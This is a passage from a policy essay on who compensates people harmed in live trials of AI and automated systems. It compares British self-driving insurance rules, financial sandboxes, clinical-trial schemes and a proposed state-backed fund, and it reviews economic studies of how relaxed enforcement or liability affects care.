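| Driverless pilot in Britain | The vehicle's insurer | The victim proves only that the vehicle caused the accident | The insurer, unless it recovers from someone else who is liable |
| British road trial with a safety driver | Usually the motor insurer | The victim usually proves fault | The insurer, and the operator through its premiums |
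| South Korean financial sandbox | The firm or its insurer | The firm proves that it was not at fault | The firm or its insurer |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sandbox | The firm | Depends on the terms of the test | The firm |
| British drug trial under industry guidelines | The drug company | The patient proves only that the trial caused the injury | The company or its insurer |
| French drug trial | The sponsor's insurer, or a public body if the sponsor was not at fault | The sponsor proves that it was not at fault | The insurer or the public |

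### Britain's rule for cars that drive themselves

Traditional motor insurance covers damage that is the driver's fault, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' article *The road ahead*. That leaves a gap when software is driving, which Parliament filled with the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for death, injury and most property damage, whether or not anyone was careless. The rule also protects people inside the car, including the policyholder.

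After paying the victim, the insurer can claim from anyone else who is liable for the injury, such as the software's developer. It has to prove whatever the victim would have had to prove, for example that the developer was negligent. A company with lawyers and engineers, rather than an injured pedestrian, therefore has to make the difficult argument about how the software failed, and the pedestrian doesn't have to wait for the result. If the insurer loses, it can only recover the cost through premiums.

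Victims may still receive less than their full loss, because a court reduces the payment by their own share of the blame. A pedestrian who loses £800,000 and is 25% responsible for the crash would receive £600,000. In Britain, Elaine Herzberg's family would have faced the argument that she was partly to blame because of how she crossed the road, but they would not have had to show that Uber was careless.

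The victim must also show that the vehicle caused the accident at least in part, and the Act does not define "caused". Suppose a four-year-old runs out from behind a van, too late for any driver or software to stop. The insurer would argue that the car was merely present. The child's lawyers would reply that the car hit her and that Parliament deliberately left fault out of the test. The lawyers' reading fits the Act's purpose better, but a court could reasonably go either way.

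An insurer can refuse to pay for a policyholder's own injuries if the policyholder altered the software in a way the policy prohibited, or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay other victims, but can then recover the money from the policyholder to the extent the policy allows.

### Which British trials the rule covers

The insurer rule applies only to vehicles that the transport secretary has officially listed as able to drive themselves safely. The vehicle must also be in a mode in which nobody controls it or needs to monitor it. A test car with a safety driver does not meet that condition, because the driver is there to monitor it.

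The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* distinguishes "trialling", which requires a safety driver, from "piloting", which is done without one. In a trial, the driver or operator remains responsible for the vehicle like any other driver, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities.

London's first robotaxi service counts as a trial. Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel and stay legally responsible throughout each journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The approval covers up to 15 cars for a year, according to the London Assembly's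 *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).

If the software in one of these cars swerved into a cyclist, she would probably have to prove negligence. The driver could say that nobody would have reacted in time, and Wayve could say that it had tested the software properly. Motor insurance is compulsory in Britain, so money should be available if her claim succeeded.

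Companies that want to remove the driver face more demanding conditions. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the vehicle must be on the official list, and its software must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The company must report certain incidents within 24 hours of learning of them, and a service that carries passengers is also expected to have a permit. The vehicle's insurance must cover the insurer's liability under the 2018 Act, so the insurer rule applies to the pilots planned from 2026 even though the main British law on self-driving vehicles is not yet fully in force.

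As a result, a cyclist has an easier claim against a car with nobody in it than against one with a safety driver. The victim of a software fault needs the same compensation in both cases. A safety driver gives the victim an obvious person to sue, but the Tempe crash showed that this can be a poor substitute for a clear rule. Parliament could extend the insurer rule to any test in which the software was driving. Premiums might rise, but operators already have to buy insurance.

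A driverless pilot also needs a "vehicle special order", which waives rules the vehicle cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. Because the victim does not have to prove fault, the objection that waivers make fault harder to prove matters only if the insurer later tries to recover the money from the developer.

California does almost the reverse. The DMV's $5 million condition is meant to ensure that money is available, but the injured person still has to establish liability.

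### What the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will change

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will abolish the official list and apply the insurer rule to vehicles that the government has authorised. A vehicle will count as driving itself whenever an authorised automation feature is engaged. The terms of the authorisation will determine when that is, so a victim should not have to argue about whether someone needed to watch the road. The person in the driving seat will also be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A safety driver in an ordinary trial, as Rafaela Vasquez was, will not have that protection.

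The government intends to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The first pilot permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). A permit granted in December 2026 could therefore run until mid-2028, after the list has been abolished. If the vehicle had not been authorised by then, the insurer rule would stop covering it partway through the pilot. The government presumably means to prevent this, but it will need transitional rules or prompt authorisations.

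The insurer rule has barely been tested in practice. Permits for driverless services became available on 15 May 2026, but by early September no operator in London had completed the first stage of the process, according to Popa. In October, the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

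### South Korea's reversed burden of proof

South Korea created several sandboxes through separate statutes, most of which took effect in 2019. Under its financial sandbox law, the Special Act on Support for Financial Innovation, a firm must compensate customers for harm from its test service unless it proves it did not act intentionally or negligently. Firms in the sandboxes for information technology and industrial products must have liability insurance. If they cannot get it, they must agree with the responsible ministry on another way to pay compensation.

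Reversing the burden of proof matters most when nobody can explain what went wrong. Suppose an AI system moves a customer's savings into a risky fund, and neither side's experts can say why. Under ordinary negligence law, the customer loses because she cannot prove that the firm was careless. The South Korean rule instead requires the firm to prove that it was careful, and she wins because it cannot. The firm is usually better able to provide evidence because it has the software's records.

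The rule still leaves some victims without compensation. A firm that kept to its regulator's conditions would argue that its compliance proved it had taken care, and if the court agreed, the customer would get nothing. The exception to the insurance duty could also weaken protection where it matters most, because insurers are most likely to refuse cover for untried and dangerous products. If a ministry accepts a start-up's own funds instead of insurance, the judgment-proof problem remains.

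### Compensation in the FCA's sandbox

When the FCA designed its sandbox in 2015, it considered four ways to protect customers. It could:

- limit tests to customers who had given informed consent after learning about the risks and the available compensation, as in a clinical trial;
- agree on disclosure, protection and compensation separately for each test;
- give customers the same rights as customers of any other authorised firm;
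- make firms promise to cover all customers' losses, including investment losses, and show that they had the money.

The FCA preferred to decide case by case. This is sensible for a scheme that covers both payment apps and investment advice, because a firm that had to refund every investment loss would be insuring its customers against falls in the market. But it makes a customer's protection depend on the terms of the particular test. The FCA can promise in a no-action letter not to discipline a firm over the test, while still expecting the firm to compensate customers.

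Where the Financial Ombudsman Service covers the activity, consumers can complain to it for free instead of going to court. It decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so a consumer can succeed without proving legal negligence, but the state does not pay any compensation awarded.

In 2025 the FCA added AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers. It gives them regulatory and technical support while the system goes into use but does not suspend their duties, so customers have broadly the same claims as they would outside the scheme. It has no separate compensation fund.

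### Clinical trials

Medicine has the longest experience of compensating people injured in experiments. Article 76 of EU Regulation 536/2014, which governs trials of medicines, requires member states to have a compensation system for participants, through insurance, a guarantee or an equivalent arrangement suited to the nature and extent of the risk. The sponsor (the company or institution running the trial) and the doctor who conducts it must both use this system.

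The regulation does not settle whether the participant must prove fault, and national laws vary. German law requires insurance that pays even if nobody is liable, with at least €500,000 available for a death or permanent inability to work. In France, the sponsor must compensate a participant unless it proves that nobody involved in the trial was at fault. If the sponsor proves this, the participant can apply to a public compensation body for medical accidents.

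In Britain, compensation for injuries in drug trials rests partly on a promise by the industry. Under guidelines from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a company pays a patient if the trial drug or a trial procedure probably caused the injury. The patient does not have to show negligence, and can be paid even after consenting to the risk. The amount should be similar to what an English court would award. Companies pay only for serious and lasting injuries, and not because a drug failed to work.

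In trials on patients, companies undertake "without legal commitment" to compensate people for injuries even when no one was at fault. Healthy volunteers in the earliest trials have a firmer right, because the industry's guidance calls for a binding contract. Patients in trials that the National Health Service sponsors have less protection, because it generally covers only negligence and does not promise in advance to pay without fault.

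A promise of compensation also depends on the company's ability to pay. In March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London suffered organ failure after receiving TGN1412, an experimental antibody from the German start-up TeGenero. The company had reportedly insured the trial for £2 million, and it became insolvent within months. Compensation guidelines could not cover the shortfall, so a no-fault rule also needs adequate insurance.

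### Tran's proposal for a state-backed fund

Tran would go further than any of these schemes by having the state guarantee compensation for everyone injured in an AI sandbox. People would claim from a public fund without proving negligence or a defect. The fund would run alongside existing strict liability rules, and Tran leaves its detailed design to each country.

The model for these schemes is the vaccine injury programme that Congress created in 1986. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus had driven manufacturers out of the market, and by 1984 only one American company still made it. The programme compensates injured people without a finding of fault. No-fault schemes for vaccine injuries spread during the COVID-19 pandemic, from 28 countries in December 2019 to more than 130 two years later.

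Tran's case is partly that the state helps create the risk, for the public's benefit, and that fault is hard to prove. Tran adds that small firms, especially in poorer countries, might otherwise stay out of sandboxes for fear of a claim they could not afford, and that people may trust experiments more if they know someone will compensate them when a test goes wrong.

The point about proof is the most persuasive, although a no-fault fund removes only part of the difficulty, because a claimant still has to show that the AI system caused the harm. The American vaccine programme eases this with an official table of injuries, each with a time limit. If a listed injury appears within its period, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. An AI fund would need a similar presumption. For a system that sorts patients' messages, it might presume that the software caused the harm if the logs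 show that it gave an urgent message a low priority and the patient became seriously ill before anyone read it.

Such presumptions would be harder to write for some of the harms Tran wants to address, including discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. These harms can affect millions of people slightly, with no date or diagnosis to check. A fund could more realistically start with physical injuries and measurable financial losses.

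The fear that liability will keep firms away has less support. Tran acknowledges that there is no clear evidence yet that liability rules have held back AI, and that the argument is mainly conceptual. The case for acting early is that a crisis like the one in vaccines would be hard to repair. But Congress had evidence that vaccine manufacturers were leaving the market, and AI developers have shown no comparable reluctance.

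A fund limited to sandbox trials would also exclude many victims. It would not have covered Elaine Herzberg, because Arizona had no sandbox when Uber's car killed her, or the victims of the 2026 hacking tests, which took place outside any sandbox.

### Whether a fund would make firms less careful

The main objection is that a firm has less reason to prevent accidents if someone else pays for them. If a fund compensated every injured patient and required nothing from the firm, the start-up that sorts patients' messages would save $100,000 by dropping its nurses, and the fund's expected payments would rise from $100,000 to $300,000.

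Tran replies that a state can keep firms careful by other means even if they do not pay for all the harm. Firms might also report problems more openly if they did not fear a lawsuit, and regulators could learn from the fund's records which kinds of trial were dangerous. Tran is right that other means can work, since a well-enforced fine would keep the nurses in place. But a sandbox may suspend fines too, and a firm that faces neither fines nor damages has only its reputation and its place in the sandbox to lose.

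The American vaccine injury compensation programme is a misleading model for AI sandboxes. It largely shields manufacturers from lawsuits over a vaccine's design, but regulators examine each vaccine's safety before doctors give it to millions of people. Products in a sandbox have not passed the usual checks, so a similar fund would reduce liability for products that regulators have examined less closely.

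A levy on participants would raise money but would not by itself restore their incentive to be careful. Congress funds compensation for vaccine injuries with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and a careless manufacturer pays the same rate as a careful one. A flat levy on sandbox firms would have the same flaw as a flat insurance premium.

The levy could instead depend on precautions, like the performance-based premiums that Amir and colleagues propose for AI legal services. They also propose deductibles, the part of each claim that the firm pays itself. A sandbox authority might be able to price a first trial more easily than an insurer, because it has already agreed the safeguards and can ask for the logs. It could charge the start-up more if the nurses stopped checking messages, without waiting for an accident.

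The fund would answer the objection more directly if it paid the patient first and then sued any firm that had taken too little care, much as a British motor insurer can claim from a developer. If the fund won, the firm would pay for all the harm. To make the start-up keep the nurses, the fund would need a success rate of more than a third. Patients suing on their own would need the same rate, but the fund would be more likely to reach it because it would handle many claims, could afford experts, and could make access to the software's records a condition of joining the sandbox.

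The fund cannot recover from a judgment-proof firm. A levy based on care would still work, because the firm pays it while solvent. Compulsory insurance with a premium based on care would have the same effect and would also give the fund an insurer to recover from.

With both measures, firms would again have a strong reason to take reasonable care, and the public would pay mainly for accidents that such care did not prevent. France already divides the cost of injuries in drug trials in roughly this way. Firms might still run more or larger trials than they would if they had to pay for every injury. Tran accepts this and describes the scheme as a kind of innovation subsidy. The subsidy is easier to defend for a trial that could benefit patients generally than for one that mainly helps a company launch a product.

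State funding, unlike Utah's indemnity from Doctronic, could also make officials more careful about which firms they admit. The effect would be small if the money came from the general budget, because the officials who approve trials would not notice the expense. They would notice if part of each payment came out of the sandbox authority's own budget, but they might then also reject useful trials or resist valid claims. An independent body would therefore have to decide who gets compensation.

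## What happened to care when enforcement or liability was relaxed

The fear that a compensation fund or a regulator's promise not to enforce rules will make firms less careful is based mostly on theory. Economists have tested parts of that theory in older industries where enforcement or liability suddenly weakened. None of the studies below looked at an AI system, but they give some idea of when leniency makes people careless.

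### The American pandemic policy on pollution

On 26 March 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it did not expect to penalise companies for missing routine monitoring, testing, training or reporting if it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020), the policy applied retroactively from 13 March, and in June the EPA decided to end it on 31 August. The think tank AEI defended this very large-scale use of enforcement discretion, arguing that companies still had to keep their emissions within the same limits.

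Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, tested whether pollution rose anyway. Using the EPA's register of sites that release toxic chemicals, they compared 650 counties with at least six sites to 1,456 counties with one to five. The policy applied everywhere, but the first group had more plants that could take advantage of it. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, which removes the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as a national fall in traffic. They also adjusted for stay-at-home orders and for how far people were travelling, measured from mobile phone data.

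Between late February and late April 2020, fine particle pollution rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre more in the counties with many sites. Persico and Johnson also estimated the effect on COVID-19, which this pollution can make worse. Their estimates changed from the May draft to the July slides and then to the published article, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*.

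| Version | Extra soot | Extra COVID-19 cases | Extra COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, May 2020 | 9% in one passage, 12% in others | Nearly double | Nearly double |
| Slides, July 2020 | 13% | 39% | 19% |
| Published article | 12% | 53% | 11% |

The soot figure is fairly steady, but the health figures move so much that they deserve little weight.

Even the soot figure has a serious weakness. Counties with many sites averaged about 359,000 people, against 47,000 in the others, and the pandemic did not affect big and small counties in the same way. The May draft also covers only two months of one year, so it cannot rule out that soot levels in industrial counties normally diverge from levels elsewhere in spring. Andrew Wheeler, then head of the EPA, rejected the findings, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*.

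It is also unclear how the policy would have caused the increase. *More Permission to Pollute*, an analysis by EDGI, a group that tracks environmental data, found that few facilities had claimed the COVID-19 exemption. If that is right, any extra pollution came from a general sense that nobody was checking, or from something other than the policy.

Pollution reports seem to have fallen while the policy was in force, according to SkyTruth's *EPA’s temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022), an intern's analysis for an environmental group. This is weak evidence about whether companies took more or less care, because reports would fall if factories ran less and polluted less, but also if companies stopped bothering to report. A regulator that relies on an AI company's own count of incidents has the same difficulty.

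The pandemic policy most resembles the CFPB's general retreat from disparate impact, because companies could benefit without joining a scheme or accepting supervision. It is much less informative about a case like Doctronic's, where the company had to send the state monthly reports in return for relief from one set of rules.

### Coal plants while the inspectors were away

A government shutdown is a cleaner test because it removed the inspectors without a pandemic. When the EPA ran out of money on 29 December 2018, it sent home all but about 1,000 of its 14,000 employees for 30 days. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, found that coal-fired power plants released more soot during that time.

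*Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (2020), an earlier draft of the study, compared each of 204 power plants with itself on the same dates in the five previous winters, because every plant had lost its federal inspectors at once and there was no unaffected group for comparison. It adjusted for the weather and for how much electricity each plant produced. Soot from the chimneys isn't measured continuously, so the study used satellite readings of haze within three kilometres of each plant. The haze was 15% to 20% thicker than expected. Soot fell back to its earlier level once the inspectors returned, according to The Invading Sea (2025), a news site that carried the researchers' own summary.

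Emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not detectably rise. Sensors inside the smokestacks record those gases continuously, even when the government is shut down.

In the draft, Zhang and colleagues also tested how the plants did it. Switching to cheaper, dirtier coal should have changed the plants' carbon dioxide emissions, and starting up old, inefficient units should have reduced the electricity they got from the same fuel. Neither happened, so the researchers concluded that the plants had temporarily switched off their soot controls. As a rough guide to the motive, they estimated that running a scrubber, another kind of pollution control, costs an average plant about $23,000 a day.

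The main weakness is the comparison with earlier winters, because something else about that January could have thickened the haze. The researchers tested false, earlier start dates for the shutdown and found no effect, which is reassuring. However, a joint test of all the days before the shutdown did find differences from previous years, which they attributed to the length of the period. Clouds and snow also limited satellite readings to fewer than a fifth of the plant-days in the shutdown winter.

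This study is probably the most useful one for anyone designing an AI trial. In the same month, the same companies released more soot, which only an inspector would catch, but no more sulphur dioxide or other pollutants that a sensor would catch. This fits the example of the start-up that sorts patients' messages, which benefited from dropping the nurses only if officials were unlikely to notice. A sandbox that relaxes a rule but receives the system's logs every week is closer to the sulphur dioxide case. The reports every six months or so that the FDA suggests for its TEMPO pilot are closer to the soot case.

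There are two reasons for caution in applying the study to AI trials. First, instruments can measure sulphur dioxide but not bad medical advice, so a person has to read the logs and judge them. Second, a power plant had nothing to gain by behaving well that January, whereas a company in a trial usually wants something from the regulator afterwards, so the study may overstate how careless a trial participant would become.

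### Owners and pilots of older aircraft

Weaker liability can make accidents rarer if the person who loses the right to sue is also best able to prevent the accident. American makers of small aircraft faced lawsuits over planes built decades earlier. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in planes with fewer than 20 seats once the plane was more than 18 years old.

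Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, recognized that the law was close to an experiment. A manufacturer makes its main safety decisions when it designs a plane and can do little to change them when the plane turns 18. Any sudden change in accidents at that age should therefore reflect changes in how owners and pilots behave.

Owners and pilots matter because most accidents depend on the care of two parties. Suppose a manufacturer would have to pay 60% of the loss from a crash and the owner would bear the rest. The manufacturer then gains only 60 cents for every dollar of harm its own precautions prevent, and the owner gains 40 cents for every dollar that better maintenance prevents. Both take too little care. Making the manufacturer pay everything corrects its behaviour and removes the owner's financial reason to be careful. Making it pay nothing does the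 reverse. (Courts can ease the problem by reducing damages for a careless victim, as Arizona's do.)

Helland and Tabarrok drew 20,000 aircraft from federal records for 1982 to 2003 and compared planes over 18 years old with younger planes, before and after the law. The chance of an accident fell by 11.2% for the planes that lost coverage. When they used only the years after 1994 and followed planes as they turned 18, they found a drop of 11.6%. When they repeated the test as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no effect. The published version, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), has a larger figure of 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) on Marginal Revolution, a blog he co-writes.

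Pilots also seem to have flown more cautiously. They flew much less at night, when crashes are more often fatal, and owners retired old planes sooner. Helland and Tabarrok had data on seat belts and inspections only from accident records, which over-represent careless pilots. So they looked at accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, reasoning that bad weather affects careful and careless pilots alike. In those accidents, pilots of planes that had lost coverage were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans, and their planes were more likely to have been inspected recently.

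The 2008 draft found a fall only in minor accidents. These made up 12% of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce the overall drop. Helland and Tabarrok thought this effect too large and gave it little weight. The result is also hard to reconcile with their estimate that the law saved about 58 lives a year, since minor accidents rarely kill anyone. By the time the paper was published, Tabarrok could report that both minor and major accidents not involving mechanical failure had declined. That fits the explanation better, because pilots have more control over those accidents.

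The study's larger limitation is that it cannot show what manufacturers do when they are no longer liable, because the test depended on their designs already being fixed. Helland and Tabarrok also warn that the result may not hold for other products, since aviation is heavily regulated and gives its users a great deal of safety information.

Live trials of AI differ from the aviation case in two ways. The developer can change its software during the trial, so removing liability could immediately affect how much care it takes. The people at risk also often cannot take precautions. An aircraft owner can order an extra inspection, but Elaine Herzberg could not inspect Uber's car, and a patient cannot tell whether a message-sorting system has misread her symptoms. Consent differs too. Pilots' associations lobbied for the 1994 law because they decided that having manufacturers back in business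 was worth giving up lawsuits, whereas bystanders in a trial have not agreed to any such exchange.

The study applies better to the organisations that host AI trials and the staff who monitor them. A hospital that expected the developer to pay for every accident would have less reason to make sure its nurses answered the software's alerts. This supports keeping some liability on the deployer, but it gives little reason to reduce the developer's share when the injured person could not have prevented the accident.

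### The cost of too much liability

Before 1994, heavy liability may have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in the air. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they blame this rise for a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft. Owners kept flying their old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

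The weakest claim is that liability caused the whole collapse in sales. Fuel prices, recessions and the large stock of durable second-hand planes could also have reduced sales. If liability caused only half the fall, it would account for a smaller share of the extra accidents.

Medical implants provide firmer evidence that liability can suppress new products. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, studied a sudden rise in the legal risk facing American companies that supplied polymers to implant makers. Using the same difference-in-differences method as Persico and Johnson, they found that innovation in implants fell substantially, but patents on the polymers did not change significantly.

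A supplier may earn very little from implants and still face a ruinous claim if one fails, so it has good reason to stop selling to implant makers. The makers then struggle to build anything new, even if they are willing to accept liability themselves.

In a later article, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo followed leading medical device firms through lawsuits. Both sued and unsued firms introduced fewer new products in the categories where litigation occurred. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms did not slow their patenting.

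Both studies count innovations but do not measure what patients lost or gained. A drop in new products could mean that patients missed a good implant, or that a firm abandoned a bad one, which is what liability is supposed to achieve. The figures therefore cannot show that the law was too strict, although they do show that it can affect companies it did not target.

AI trials have similar supply chains. Many start-ups build their products on a general-purpose model from a much larger company, and that company might refuse to serve medical trials if it expected to be sued as the defendant with the most money. Tran found no clear evidence that liability had held back AI in this way. The risk should also be smaller for a trial than for a pacemaker or a plane, which can stay in use for decades. A six-month trial with 250 patients limits the number of claims, and most should surface fairly soon.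 A single large claim could still bankrupt a start-up, but that is a better argument for insurance than for immunity.

### Leniency for firms that report themselves

Since the 1990s, the EPA has had an audit policy under which it reduces or waives penalties for firms that find their own violations, disclose them promptly, correct them and take steps to stop them happening again.

Firms have mostly used the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-audit policy to disclose minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared cases filed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with violations that regulators had found themselves. More than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping.

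The way the discount works may partly explain this. The EPA reduces the part of a fine that punishes the firm but still takes back whatever the firm saved by breaking the law. As an invented example, suppose a firm has a 10% chance of getting caught. If it saved $1,000 by not filing a form and faces a further $50,000 punishment, confessing costs $1,000 and staying silent costs $5,100 on average, so it confesses. If it skipped $2 million of equipment and faces a further $500,000 punishment, confessing costs $2 million and staying silent costs $250,000 on average, so it stays silent. The offer therefore gives firms that saved the most the least reason to confess. These firms also have to worry about criminal charges, since Pfaff and Sanchirico note that the EPA left its intentions on prosecution uncertain.

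The comparison cannot show whether firms were hiding serious violations, because nobody can count the ones that neither the firm nor the regulator reported. Firms that audit themselves may just commit fewer serious violations.

Toffel and Short (2011) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. Regulators shifted their attention away from firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. Those firms then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment does not seem to have made them careless.

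But firms chose whether to come forward, and the ones that did may have been improving already. In an earlier version, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement, including fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution, at facilities with clean records but none at facilities with a history of problems. Leniency may therefore work best as a way for regulators to spend less effort on firms that were already trustworthy.

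That is hard to use in a first AI trial, because a start-up usually has no record. A regulator could supervise closely at first and relax as the start-up builds a record, roughly as Utah planned with Doctronic's three phases.

The pollution studies also suggest that voluntary reporting is a poor source of information about serious accidents, although the AI hacking incidents of 2026 are a partial exception. Anthropic disclosed break-ins, not missing paperwork, and no regulator had offered it a reduced penalty for reporting them. It disclosed them after similar incidents involving OpenAI's models had become public news, which may have made silence look riskier. Studies of the EPA's policy have reached different conclusions about whether the threat of inspection makes firms come forward.

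### Sandboxes and the missing comparison

Researchers who study financial sandboxes have mostly asked whether the schemes help firms. Cornelli and co-authors followed firms in the British FCA's sandbox and measured their funding and survival, not harm to their customers. The FCA also chose which firms to admit, so a good record afterwards may partly reflect that selection.

A better-funded start-up is more likely to be able to pay damages, which gives it more reason to take care. But new investors may also press it to sign up customers faster than it can check on them. A firm's bank balance doesn't show which effect is stronger.

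The AI trials have produced some safety data, but the data cannot show whether the same company would have been more careful with the rule in force. Upstart's monitor compared different versions of one lender's model, and Doctronic's physicians checked its prescription renewals one by one.

Harm is also difficult to measure in a small trial. If an AI system made a dangerous error once in 2,000 prescription renewals under normal enforcement, and forbearance doubled that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The first two phases of Doctronic's trial cover 1,250 patients.

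Care is easier to measure because firms take precautions, or skip them, every day. A regulator with several participants could randomly choose whose logs to read every week and whose to read every six months, tell the firms, and then count how often each one skipped a check it had agreed to make. This would repeat the comparison between soot and sulphur dioxide in live AI trials. Both groups would have to keep complete logs, and the regulator would have to exclude trials in which a missed check could quickly kill someone.
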